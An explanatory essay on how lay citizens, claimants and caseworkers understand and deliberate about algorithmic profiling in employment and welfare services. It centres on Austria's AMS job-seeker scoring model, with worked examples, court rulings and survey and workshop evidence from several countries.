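# How lay citizens understand and deliberate about algorithmic decisions in employment and welfare services

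## Scoring job-seekers and benefit claimants: the systems the public is asked to judge

Public employment services are the state agencies that register job-seekers, pay or check their benefits, and assign them training and support. They do not have enough counselling hours and course places for all their clients. Officials at welfare agencies, similarly, cannot look closely at the file of every claimant (anyone who applies for or receives a benefit). Many of these agencies have adopted automated decision systems, software that makes a decision about a person or recommends one to an official. Such a system may calculate a benefit, select applications for a fraud check (Amsterdam tried a model for this) or estimate how likely a job-seeker is to find work.

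The people the software makes decisions about, its decision subjects, seldom know much about how it works, and neither do most voters. Researchers and some public bodies have nevertheless begun to ask lay people, those without technical training in algorithms or machine learning, whether such systems should be used and on what terms. How well they can answer depends partly on what they have to judge. A system built for Austria's employment service is a good example because its developers published enough of it for anyone to work through a case by hand.

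### Coded rules, statistical models and the caseworker

Some of this software only applies written rules, such as a formula that sets a claimant's benefit according to past earnings and length of contributions. Two claimants with the same facts get the same result, and anyone who knows the law can check it. But a rule can still be wrong for many people at once. In October 2026 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, said it would pay out about €135 million to more than 100,000 people, according to News.at's *Nach Urteil* (2026). One low earner had exposed the faulty rule by going to court. The AMS had calculated her benefit from a salary reduced by a 3% insurance contribution that she, like others in her position, had never had to pay.

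Statistical models are harder to prove wrong. They estimate from past cases how features such as age or schooling are related to an outcome, then apply that pattern to a new person. If a model gives a job-seeker a 65% chance of finding work and she finds none, that doesn't make the estimate wrong, since it implies that 35 in 100 such people won't find work. Errors show up only across many people, so a single job-seeker's case provides little evidence of one.

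Employment services use these models for profiling, which means sorting people into groups by a predicted outcome. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) distinguish statistical profiling from the judgement of a caseworker (the official or counsellor who deals with the job-seeker) and from fixed rules, such as offering extra support after a certain time out of work. In practice, services combine these methods. The software may propose a group that the caseworker can overrule, and how far caseworkers could really use that power became one of the legal questions in Austria.

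### One job-seeker's score

The AMS algorithm, officially the labour-market-chances assistance system or AMAS, predicts each job-seeker's chance of employment. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) describe the method in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, on behalf of Synthesis Forschung, the firm that developed it. The algorithm uses logistic regression, a standard technique that uses past data to find a weight for each feature, adds up the weights that apply to a person and converts the sum into a probability.

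The features are gender, age band, citizenship (Austria, another EU country, elsewhere), education, health impairment, care duties, occupation (production or services), the state of the regional labour market, and the person's record over the previous four years: days in work, spells of registered unemployment and their length, and any AMS courses or subsidised jobs. Care duties count only for women. The AMS defended this by saying its data showed that care duties affected women's employment but not men's.

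Each person gets two scores. The short-term score is the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term score is the chance of at least 180 such days within two years. Anyone above 66% on the short-term score goes into the high group, anyone below 25% on the long-term score goes into the low group, and everyone else goes into the middle group.

Holl and colleagues printed the full equation for one short-term model, the one for people with a complete four-year record at the start of a spell of unemployment. With z standing for the sum of the weights, it reads:

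z = 0.10 + the weights of all features that apply

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The 0.10 on its own is the score of a reference person, an Austrian man under 30 with compulsory schooling, steady work in services, no health impairment, no earlier unemployment in the period and a home in a favourable region. His chance is 52%. The model scores everyone else by adding to or subtracting from the 0.10.

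One example is a 38-year-old Austrian shop assistant with a child, who has finished an apprenticeship and lives in the same kind of region. She has worked for at least three quarters of the past four years and registered as unemployed in one of them, for less than six months and without taking a course. Her weights are −0.14 for being a woman, −0.13 for her age, +0.28 for the apprenticeship, −0.15 for care duties and +0.65 for the earlier spell of unemployment. Added to the 0.10, they give 0.61, which is a chance of 65%, about one percentage point short of the high group.

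The table changes one thing about her at a time, except in the third row, where gender also removes the weight for care duties.

| Job-seeker | Sum of weights | Short-term chance | Above 66%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop assistant | 0.61 | 65% | No |
| The same woman without care duties | 0.76 | 68% | Yes |
| A man with a child and the same record | 0.90 | 71% | Yes |
| The same woman at 50 | 0.04 | 51% | No |
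| The same woman in a weak region (type 4 of 5) | −0.22 | 45% | No |
| The same woman with no earlier unemployment | −0.04 | 49% | No |

Moving the cut-off can change a person's group just as a change in their characteristics can. At 64% the shop assistant would join the high group, and at 70% the woman without care duties would drop out of it. Two of the rows may surprise people who have followed only the public argument about gender. Living in a weak region lowers her chance far more than being a woman does, and an earlier spell of unemployment raises it, presumably because the data contain many seasonal workers whose employers lay them off and take them back.

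This equation is one of 96, because the AMS has a separate model for each combination of two scores, four populations (people with full records, young people, people with a "migration background" and people with fragmented careers) and twelve points in time between the first day of unemployment and the 48th month. The printed equation is also a simplification. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, note that the regression stands in for a procedure that sorts people into groups with the same combination of features, and that the AMS has not disclosed the details of this procedure.

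### Whether a low score brings more help or less

The shop assistant's 65% matters only because the AMS planned to base its support for job-seekers on such scores. In a letter to Austria's equal-treatment ombud, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), the AMS explained that people in the high group would get light-touch service, and that its board wanted to exclude them from longer courses, which tend to prolong unemployment for people who would soon find a job anyway. The middle group would get more intensive counselling. For the low group, the AMS planned a choice between that counselling and an outside organisation offering at least twice as much contact.

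So the subtractions for gender and care duties work in the shop assistant's favour if she wants a course. The man with the same record and a child at home scores six points higher and loses access to it. The AMS made this argument for women in general, noting that they were overrepresented in the middle group and underrepresented in the high and low groups.

The argument is weaker for the low group, in which older job-seekers and refugees were overrepresented. AlgorithmWatch's *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* reported that this group would receive less help. Allhutter and colleagues (2020), who analysed the official documents in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reached a similar conclusion, because the agency planned to focus its spending for training and other programmes on the middle group. The AMS could answer that the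 low group would get more contact time, and that it intended to pay employers higher hiring subsidies for people with lower chances. But it also planned to make its most expensive offers, such as intensive skilled-worker training, depend on a caseworker's forecast that they would succeed. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether help means contact time or money for training, and the low group does lose if it means money for training.

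As Kern and colleagues point out, a profiling system's weights alone don't show whether it favours or harms a group, because the effect also depends on whom the agency gives priority. If a model marks women down, they will get more support from an agency that prioritises people with low predicted chances, but can get less from one that prioritises people in the middle.

The sign of a weight also varies across the 96 models. The AMS pointed out that being a woman adds to the score for people already unemployed for a long time. It also does so in the model for young adults. Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt that model from its published weights and found that it was more likely to place young women in the high group than young men, including women who then failed to find work. The gender bias they measured therefore deprived women of support by raising their scores.

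### What the agency wanted and what critics feared

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, list three aims behind the system: more efficient counselling, more effective support and less arbitrary decisions. Austria's Court of Auditors was pressing the AMS to become more efficient, and the social affairs ministry hoped for savings in staff and money. The agency expected support to become more effective because, in its experience, costly programmes did little for the hiring chances of people with the best or worst job prospects. A model could make decisions less arbitrary in that it gives two people with the same features the same score, while two caseworkers may not. According to Austria's Ombudsman Board, caseworkers also rated job-seekers' chances lower than the software did. Allhutter and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers may simply have been cautious.

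The most vocal objection was that the system discriminated. The AMS replied that the model only reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market, which is a fair enough description of the weights. Allhutter and colleagues were more worried about what happens when the agency acts on the scores. If people in the low group receive less training and therefore find fewer jobs, those outcomes enter the data for the next version of the model, which then gives similar people low scores again. This is plausible, but nobody could observe it because the system never went into regular use, and caseworkers who overrule scores would weaken the effect.

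They also objected to how little information the model uses. It records health only as yes or no and omits motivation and social skills. Almost every feature describes the job-seeker rather than employers, although the law allows the AMS to collect data on how firms recruit. Someone reading the score could easily conclude that job-seekers cause their own unemployment.

The AMS expected caseworkers to make up for these gaps by questioning each score, discussing it with the client and correcting it where necessary. This takes time, which the system was supposed to save. In Poland, caseworkers using a similar system hardly ever changed the group the software suggested.

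On accuracy, the AMS reported that at least 80% of the people the model placed in the high group met the short-term target, and that at least 85% of those in the low group missed the long-term one. Neither figure covers the middle group or measures how many people who would have found work by themselves the model failed to identify.

Achterhold and colleagues ran the first test with outside data, using records of 678 job-seekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. The young-adult model classified 67% of their test cases correctly. Out of every 100 people, roughly 34 find work within the period. The model puts about ten people in the high group, five of whom find no work and would have gone without support they needed. It puts only five of the 34 who do find work in that group, and the other 29 would have received support they could have done without.

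The sample is small, young and from one city, and the researchers had to approximate some features, such as care duties, from survey answers, so the results don't give the error rate for a 50-year-old in Tyrol. They do show that "one third wrong" covers two different mistakes. An agency short of money will mind most about the 29, whereas a job-seeker has more reason to fear being among the five. Raising the cut-off makes the group of five smaller and the group of 29 larger.

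### From pilot to court

Schmude and colleagues say development of the system began in 2015, while AlgorithmWatch dates the agency's programme from 2016 and puts the cost of the statistical analysis at €240,000. In October 2018 the AMS announced a national rollout, and a test phase began the following month. In April 2019 the agency told the equal-treatment ombud that it had only analysed and categorised people and had not yet based anyone's treatment on the model. In its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem*, the ministry (BMASGK, 2019) promised that a research institute would monitor the system's introduction. The launch was due on 1 July 2020, but AMS (2020) told the digital-rights group epicenter.works that the pandemic had made that date impossible.

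Before a new date arrived, the data protection authority intervened. On 16 August 2020 it banned the system from the start of 2021, saying it lacked a legal basis, but the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December, according to a ministry reply published by Parlament Österreich. The court held that the law governing the AMS already allowed it to assess people's chances from certain personal data.

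The authority appealed, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled on 21 December 2023. According to the judgment (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the authority had found a breach of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The authority conceded that internal guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers. But it argued that some decisions might still rest on the score alone, because the guidelines did not bind the AMS and nobody could review compliance with them.

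Schmude and colleagues say the AMS algorithm was never used live and has been on hold since 2021. As of late 2026, there is no public sign that the AMS has revived it. Lay people in studies of the algorithm are therefore judging a detailed plan, and much of the information they would need about its effects does not exist.

### Similar systems elsewhere

Austria came late to statistical profiling of job-seekers. Australia has classified them with a weighted score since the 1990s, and US states have been required since then to predict which claimants will use up their unemployment benefit, so that those people can be sent to re-employment workshops. In their 2021 survey of the field, Kern and colleagues also listed Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Sweden as countries that discussed, tested or used statistical profiling, while Germany relied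 almost entirely on caseworkers. The survey is five years old, and individual systems may have changed or closed since. Most used logistic regression, as Austria's did. The Flemish service in Belgium also used data on which vacancies people clicked on its website. Many of the countries gave priority to people at the highest risk of long-term unemployment, whereas Austria had planned to concentrate on the middle group.

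### Value questions and technical questions

Data can settle some disputes about such a system, such as how often people in the high group get jobs, whether the model errs more often for women than for men, and whether it predicts better than caseworkers do. Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on those numbers. Should an agency spend scarce money where it produces the most new jobs, or on the people who are worst off? May it use someone's gender at all? Is it worse to leave a person without help or to help one who would have managed alone?

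A single design choice often involves both a technical question and a value judgement, and technical language can hide the judgement. For example, the AMS told the ombud that it had set the cut-offs of 66% and 25% to reach the hit rates it wanted. Holl and colleagues explain how a statistician can place a cut-off so that it catches successes and failures equally well. A statistician can also calculate how many errors of each sort a cut-off produces, but has no special authority to decide how many unneeded courses are acceptable to avoid wrongly turning away one job-seeker. The targets raise the same problem. The AMS chose to count 90 days of work in seven months as success, whatever the job paid, and the Ombudsman Board criticised it for not explaining the time spans.

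This is a strong reason to ask the public, since training in statistics gives nobody a greater right to settle such questions. But lay judgement can also go wrong here. Someone who finds the −0.14 for women offensive might vote to remove gender and care duties from the model. Without those two weights, the shop assistant scores 71%, moves into the high group and loses her chance of a longer course. (Developers would also re-estimate the other weights, so the exact figure would differ.) The voter may still be right to object to the use of gender on principle, but ought to know who would be worse off as a result. Deleting a feature also may not remove its influence. Kern and colleagues cite a study of the Flemish system, which left out sensitive characteristics but still wrongly classed migrants as high-risk more often, because other features such as language skills carried much of the same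 information.

An opinion poll would record the voter's first reaction. Deliberation, a discussion in which people weigh information and reasons to reach a judgement, lets the voter learn about the shop assistant first. Schmude and colleagues take their account of deliberation from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that arguments must rest on a shared understanding of the facts and stay open to challenge. Deliberation on public questions usually takes place in a mini-public, a group of citizens who learn about an issue and then deliberate on it. In most cases, the members are chosen by lot to resemble the population. Mini-publics risk groupthink, in which members put agreement ahead of argument.

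## What people know and want before anything is explained to them

People who join a mini-public arrive with opinions about AI, but many have probably never considered its use in a job centre or benefits office. Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024) report in *Automation scenarios* that only a minority of citizens know that public bodies automate decisions. Researchers have nonetheless asked thousands of citizens what they want, and the answers depend on the task, the country and whether the respondent claims benefits.

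### Self-rated knowledge and support

Norwegians say they know more about AI than they did a few years ago, and their support for using it in the public sector has grown along with that knowledge. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025) presents these preliminary findings from a research project that has tracked opinion since 2018. The project also compared 4,206 citizens with 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. Administrators rated their own knowledge highest, and were the most optimistic that AI would improve public services and the most supportive of using it to resettle refugees. Citizens reported the least knowledge and were the most sceptical, with elected representatives in between. The project's summary doesn't include figures for these differences.

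According to the Norwegian Panel of Public Administrators, the administrators work in ministries and in the directorates and agencies under them. So enthusiasm is greatest among the people most likely to introduce such systems. The comparison does not establish that citizens are sceptical because they know less, since it relied on reported understanding (how well people say they understand something). Results for tested understanding (how well they answer questions or solve tasks about it) may differ.

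In other countries, support for AI depends on the task. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports a November 2024 survey in the UK and Japan that measured support from 1 (none at all) to 5 (complete). British respondents averaged 2.72 for simple routine tasks and 2.23 for complex ones, while Japanese respondents averaged 3.08 and 2.75. The paper describes both publics as relatively open to AI in routine work, but the British average for that work is still below the midpoint of 3. British respondents were also more inclined to agree that AI scares them (4.9 out of 7) than that they know how it can help them (3.5). In Denmark, a third of people would let an AI decide on the spot whether they get a building permit, but only a fifth would use one for a medical diagnosis, according to the University of Southern Denmark's *Danes' support for AI in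 their interactions with the public sector*.

In October and November 2021, Kaun and colleagues ran the survey closest to the Austrian case, presenting three scenarios to 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden. One described an employment service that uses a 20-item questionnaire to score people's chances of being hired, sorts them into groups and assigns training and support accordingly. Another described a risk score for children who might come to harm in their families, and the third involved police using facial recognition. Respondents rated three statements about each scenario, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 (negative) to 4 (positive).

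| Scenario | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job-seekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Child welfare risk score | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Facial recognition by police | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

The researchers concentrate on the differences between countries, which are small. For a reader interested in employment services, the differences between scenarios are more striking. Sorting job-seekers got the lowest score in all three countries and was the only scenario to fall below the neutral point of 2.5, even though the police system came with a high rate of false alarms. The comparison is rough because the statements differed between scenarios. Perhaps respondents scored the other two higher because those systems seemed to protect someone rather than just sort people. More educated people were more sceptical of sorting job-seekers, and older people were less so. Only 15% to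 17% of those invited took part, which is normal for online panels, but the results may miss the views of people who don't answer surveys.

### Making people choose: how a conjoint experiment works

When a survey asks people what they support, they can say they want everything, whereas a conjoint experiment makes them choose. Researchers describe two or more versions of something by the same few features, vary those features from one choice to the next, and ask which version the respondent prefers. They can then infer how much transparency matters to people from how often respondents choose transparent versions over secretive ones. Respondents don't have to rate its importance themselves, which people do badly.

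*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports two such experiments from the early 2020s, with more than 3,000 people in Germany. Neither concerned welfare. The first dealt with an algorithm that helps police predict burglaries, and the second added one that predicts skin cancer. Respondents made ten choices, each between two algorithms and no algorithm at all. The algorithms differed in four features:

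- **Effectiveness:** in the first experiment, the algorithm correctly predicted 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries.
- **Transparency:** only the software company knew how it worked, or the police did too, or independent experts tested it thoroughly.
- **Involvement:** stakeholders had no say, gave their opinion or gave their consent.
- **Cost:** each household paid €6, €12 or €18 a year.

From the choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature adds to an algorithm's appeal, or utility. If U is the sum of these amounts for one algorithm, the chance that a respondent prefers algorithm A to algorithm B is:

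chance of A = e^(U_A) / (e^(U_A) + e^(U_B))

(The option of having no algorithm adds a third term to the denominator.) Each additional burglary predicted per 100 added about 0.15. Letting the police see how the algorithm works added as much as predicting 4.5 more burglaries per 100, or about 0.68. Suppose one algorithm is open to the police and predicts 5 burglaries in 100, while another is secret and predicts 10. The secret one gains 0.75 for effectiveness and loses 0.68 for secrecy, so about 52% of people would prefer it. If it predicted 15, about 70% would prefer it.

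The paper concludes that people will give up transparency and involvement for small gains in effectiveness. It is right about the direction, but whether the gains are small is debatable. Going from 5 predicted burglaries to 9.5 nearly doubles the number predicted. Where the algorithms already caught at least 85 of every 100 cases, transparency was worth slightly more than six points, and for skin cancer a rise from 85 to 91 would cut the missed cases from 15 to 9. Someone who accepts secrecy for gains of this size may still care quite a lot about transparency. Everyone also has an obvious reason to want better detection of burglary and cancer, which may not be true of a score for job-seekers.

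### Faster decisions, more wrongful rejections

The most informative evidence on benefits comes from *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), which surveyed 3,249 people in the US and the UK. It examined how many more wrongful rejections of benefit claims people would accept in return for quicker decisions, and whether claimants and non-claimants would accept the same number.

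The first survey, in February 2022, had 987 American respondents, a fifth of them claimants. They read that officials take eight weeks to handle an application, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but make 5% to 30% more false rejections. For each of the 36 combinations of speed and error, respondents rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered for themselves. The other claimants were asked to answer as a non-claimant would, and the other non-claimants as a claimant would.

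In September 2022, the researchers repeated the exercise with 1,462 people in the UK, almost half of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Officials now took four weeks, and the AI saved up to three of them but made up to 20% more false rejections. This time, people who guessed the other group's answers earned 3 pence for each guess within five points of that group's real average, up to 60 pence on top of a £1.60 fee.

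For each week saved, Americans accepted an additional 2.4 percentage points of false rejections and Britons accepted 5. Relative to their usual waiting times, the two publics were about equally tolerant. A week was a quarter of the British wait and an eighth of the American one, and both publics accepted about 0.2 points for every 1% cut in waiting time. Speed was not all that mattered, because Britons still slightly preferred officials, with an average of 45, when the AI was exactly as fast and as accurate.

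In all 36 American and 20 British combinations, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide. The table shows the average difference on the 100-point scale and how far each group misjudged the other.

| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' support for AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 lower | 5.7 lower |
| Non-claimants' guess about claimants | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
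| Claimants' guess about non-claimants | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low (not statistically significant) |

If we combine the rows, non-claimants seem mostly to have assumed that claimants think as they do. American non-claimants' guess for claimants was half a point above their own group's average, but the true figure was 5.9 points below it. British non-claimants adjusted in the right direction, but by only about a quarter of the real difference, despite the financial incentive. The researchers found no credible evidence that having claimed other benefits, knowing a claimant or expecting to become one improved the guesses.

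Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. The British figures support this well, but the American figures support it only weakly, because claimants there also guessed close to their own average, though fewer than a hundred of them made guesses.

The third survey, in December 2024, was a conjoint experiment with 800 Americans, half of them claimants. Each respondent made 30 choices between two AI programs and could not choose a human official instead. Both groups cared far more about accuracy than speed. For each 1% cut in waiting time, claimants accepted about 0.2 points of additional false rejections and non-claimants about 0.3. Halving the waiting time raised a program's chance of being chosen by 19 percentage points among non-claimants but only 11 among claimants. Speed mattered less to claimants even though they are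 the ones waiting for the money, and non-claimants overestimated how much claimants valued it.

The third survey's results on accuracy don't fit the claim that claimants have better insight into the other group's views. Claimants underestimated the importance of accuracy to non-claimants by 8 points, while non-claimants overestimated its importance to claimants by 5. The survey also can't show whether claimants are still more averse to AI than other people, because it offered no alternative to AI. The finding that they are more averse depends on the two surveys from 2022, which predate ChatGPT.

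### Why the average hides claimants

The American sample resembled the population in age, sex and ethnicity, so claimants had little influence on its average. They made up a fifth of respondents and averaged 5.9 points lower than the rest, which puts the overall average about one point from non-claimants' views and almost five points from claimants'. An agency that adjusts its system to the overall average is in effect adjusting it to non-claimants. Dong, in the Max Planck Institute's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), calls it a "dangerous assumption" that average opinion represents everyone concerned.

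The two groups also stand to lose different things. A claimant whom the system wrongly rejects may be unable to pay the rent, while a non-claimant mostly sees cheaper and faster administration. Asking the majority to consider claimants' interests won't solve this if the majority misjudges those interests, as it did in both countries. This is a good reason to survey claimants separately and to give them more seats in a mini-public than their share of the population.

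Still, a gap of six points out of 100 is small. Individual British answers to the question about an equally good AI had a standard deviation of 29 points, so claimants disagree with one another much more than the typical claimant disagrees with the typical non-claimant. An average for claimants hides these differences and doesn't show the reasons behind their answers, which have to come from claimants' own accounts of dealing with these agencies.

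### Trust in the state and the sense of control

In 2022, Schmager, Grøder and colleagues built an interactive prototype of an AI-supported welfare service and interviewed 20 people about it for *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services* (2024). They worked closely with NAV, the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration, to develop the idea, a tool for following up people on sick leave.

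The University of Agder quotes Schmager as saying that he was most surprised by how much Norwegians trusted the state, and that audiences at American conferences could hardly believe it.

The interviewees were generally positive because they trusted the government and thought the service struck a fair balance between their own needs and those of society. They were also reassured that a human stayed involved and that the service was open about its processes, its data and the model's logic. Interviews with twenty people in one high-trust country can't show how common these reasons are. The design they were reacting to already included human involvement and openness, so their approval may not extend to a system without these features.

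Surveys have produced conflicting findings on whether trust in institutions goes with support for automation. Pickering and colleagues found that people in the UK and Japan who trust their government are more supportive of AI in public administration. But in the job-seeker scenario, Kaun and colleagues found that Germans and Estonians with more trust in institutions were more sceptical. Their analysis compared people who found automated decisions equally suitable in general, which may have removed the usual link between trust and support. Alternatively, people who are happy with their institutions may see less reason to automate them.

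AI can also change how people feel about the state. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment in which people in the UK read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions, with either humans or AI doing the work. Descriptions that stressed the efficiency of AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the description mentioned that nobody could properly assess the AI's decisions, that the state could no longer manage without it, or that citizens had no way to challenge it. The paper calls this pattern "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency can hide a loss of control that people resent later. However, the experiment measured reactions to descriptions at one moment, not changes of opinion over the years.

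Being able to challenge a decision is important to people, which seems to contradict a result from Dong and colleagues. They told some British respondents that claimants could appeal to a human official. Respondents believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. Perhaps being denied a right of appeal offends people more than having one reassures them.

Even in Norway, people may think less of officials who use AI. In an experiment with 4,569 people that fAIrgov summarises, respondents saw public employees who used AI as less warm and less competent. The effect was stronger for a teacher assessing students than for an official distributing money among schools, which suggests that using AI hurts the image of caseworkers, who meet their clients in person, more than that of back-office staff.

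### What answers from people who have barely thought about it are worth

Respondents consistently wanted more speed and fewer errors, and three surveys produced an average rate of about 0.2 despite using different waiting times and, in one case, a different method. The answers therefore aren't random, but respondents had only two numbers to go on, and anyone can weigh two numbers without having a view about welfare administration. Similarly, a conjoint experiment will produce an estimate of the rate at which people trade transparency against effectiveness even if nobody in the sample had thought about either before.

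Some of the results look like reactions to a word rather than to its meaning. The German respondents valued transparency about equally whether the police merely had insight into their own algorithm or independent experts tested it thoroughly. They also did not clearly distinguish between asking stakeholders for an opinion and needing their consent. These differences are large in practice, and people who had discussed them for an afternoon would probably not treat the options as equivalent.

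General feelings about AI also explain a good deal of the variation in support for its use. In Pickering and colleagues' analysis of British support for AI in simple tasks, age, education, sex, trust, ideology and willingness to take risks accounted for 12% of the variation. Adding three questions about whether AI is frightening, beneficial and personally useful raised this to 39%. Respondents had to imagine the "simple" and "complex" tasks for themselves, so many may have just reported how they feel about AI. The analysis excluded the quarter of the British sample who had not answered all the questions it used, and people without an opinion may well be among them.

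Even precise wording can mislead. Respondents in the American conjoint experiment were told that officials wrongly reject 30% of claims and that an AI program might have a "10% higher chance" of doing so. A lay person could reasonably take that to mean either 33 or 40 wrongful rejections per 100 claims.

So these surveys are useful for identifying people's initial worries and which groups disagree, but much less useful for deciding where a cut-off should go. First reactions can also change, as they did in Norway's Deliberative Poll, where support for AI rose after participants learned about concrete uses. A missing fact can matter a great deal too. In the 2021 job-seeker scenario, the employment service would assign training and support according to people's scores, but the description apparently didn't include whether a low score would bring more help or less. Without that fact, the Austrian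 shop assistant, one point short of the high group, couldn't know whether to hope for a higher or lower score.

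## What job-seekers, claimants and caseworkers know from experience

Claimants in the American and British surveys were slightly less willing than other people to let AI decide about benefits, but their ratings don't show why. Accounts of how people apply for help supply some of the reasons. *Turning noise into signal* (Kuseyri, 2026) describes two migrants in Rotterdam. Indra was applying online for a low-income tax waiver. She was eligible, but her bank balance looked higher than usual because her rent was not due for another week. She feared that the municipality would misread the balance, so she paid the rent first and applied a week later. Amir had become unemployed after emergency surgery. To claim benefits, he had to enter a citizen service number for his wife, but she didn't have one because she was still waiting for an immigration decision. The authorities advised him to apply as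 a single parent and add her later, and the couple worried that this might be fraud.

Indra and Amir know which facts of their lives don't fit the form, what they did about it and how it felt. This is usually called experiential knowledge. A developer couldn't learn it by reading the software's code, since the official records would show only a lower balance and a single father. But Indra didn't know from experience how the municipality assesses a bank balance, so she guessed, and the higher figure might not have harmed her.

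### What job-seekers want from a profile

For *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services*, Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) brought academics, developers, officials and civil-society groups together online in May 2021 to discuss profiling and compare the AMS algorithm with the Dutch Work Profiler. The Work Profiler uses a questionnaire to predict whether someone will find work within 12 months, and selects who automatically gets a personal appointment. The participants generally preferred it, partly because people report on their own ability to work and counsellors get a detailed profile. Job-seekers' views had not come up, so the researchers held a second workshop in Berlin that October.

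This time the participants were 13 unemployed migrants from ten countries, most of them with refugee status. All were on an 18-month training course that the employment service paid for. In three groups, they discussed their dealings with counsellors and drew the online services they found missing onto poster-sized screenshots of the agency's website. They reviewed a translated version of the Work Profiler and then played consultants who had to persuade the agency to introduce new services.

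The researchers identified three needs. The job-seekers wanted human contact, and spoke warmly of counsellors who had helped them, though one woman had to stand outside the door during her own appointment. They also wanted guidance towards suitable work. A woman with a university degree complained that the agency had offered her supermarket jobs. Finally, they wanted the agency to see them as whole people. One participant said that employers in service jobs choose people partly for their personality, which a computer can't calculate.

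They also said that a low score might make someone give up looking for work, and that a profile that put pressure on people would backfire. Several had trouble with official German, which an online questionnaire would make worse. One participant, however, did not fear a bad result and expected to learn from it.

So the group did not reject profiling, provided that it guided people and did not deny them support. The AMS designed its algorithm for a different purpose, which was to direct its spending. A score of 65% does not help the Austrian shop assistant decide which jobs to apply for. If the woman with the degree took a supermarket job for 90 days, the Austrian model would count her as a success.

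The participants' openness to profiling is weak evidence that they would accept a system like Austria's, because most of them assumed that a profile would resemble the skills assessments they had taken before. The sample probably also leaves out the people with the worst experiences. All the participants had already obtained funding for a long course and spoke fairly good German. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that this level of German excluded refugees who had only recently begun to learn the language.

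Scott and colleagues conclude that minor adjustments to the software won't be enough and that employment services need a different role. The workshop shows that job-seekers can want something the designers never tried to provide. But an agency with fewer course places than clients still has to decide who gets one, and the researchers report no suggestions from participants about how to decide.

### Caseworkers as experts and lay people

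Caseworkers know the service from the inside, but most are lay people when it comes to AI. In October 2019, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller organised a workshop with the Danish Association of Social Workers, which they describe in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021). About 35 caseworkers from various Danish public services attended. After an introduction to AI, they discussed a fictional 40-year-old client with two children, an education in IT, arthritis and early signs of depression. For each of four decisions, they then voted individually on whether an algorithm could make it, advise on it or do neither.

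| Decision about the client | May decide | May advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin an internship with a "soft start" | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to switch to a less demanding internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

The votes suggest that requesting medical records is the simplest decision to automate. But only nine or ten of those present had worked in a job centre, and job-centre staff whom the researchers later interviewed described complications. A client may take the request as a sign of distrust, which makes it harder to work together afterwards. Another may have lost a job over a quarrel with the boss, which makes the records irrelevant. One caseworker had recently met a client who was about to leave a psychiatric hospital, and doctors are still working on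 a diagnosis for some such clients. Flügge and colleagues infer that even caseworkers oversimplify decisions when they think about them in the abstract. If so, workshop votes may leave out much of what the participants know.

The interviews also showed that a record may not give the real reason a client was excused from job-seeking. One caseworker had a client who had used cannabis heavily for years. Addiction was not a legal ground for excusing her from job-seeking requirements, such as sending two applications a week, but the caseworker registered her as on sick leave so that she could begin treatment. Otherwise the client would probably have missed either rehab or a meeting at the job centre, and the caseworker would have had to sanction her for missing the meeting.

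A developer who trained a model on these records would see an ordinary case of sick leave. In *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) likewise found that staff at a Danish job centre used informal classifications to make people fit the formal categories. Caseworkers can warn developers about such entries, which look normal in the data.

They were much less sure about the technique. Denmark's labour market agency had introduced an algorithm that predicts long-term unemployment, and caseworkers struggled to understand its predictions or see how they were useful. Yet some at the workshop wanted AI advice to support them in negotiations. They might use it to persuade a manager to pay for a medical report, or to persuade a client to accept an internship because most people in the same situation had benefited. The second use is risky if neither the caseworker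 nor the client can tell whether the claim is true. Other participants feared that they would lose their professional skills, as people who rely on GPS lose their sense of direction.

### Kept in the dark

Some of this ignorance results from official policy. According to Scott and colleagues, Polish officials regarded job-seekers' knowledge of the profiling system as an obstacle to running it efficiently. Job-seekers could refuse to be profiled, but then they lost their unemployed status and with it their public health care. The system recorded every time a counsellor overruled it, and some counsellors feared that their superiors were using it to watch them.

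That fear helps explain why Polish counsellors accepted the software's profile in 99.4% of cases. The figure alone could also mean that the profiles were good or that counsellors had no time to question them, but the counsellors' accounts make it more plausible that disagreement felt dangerous.

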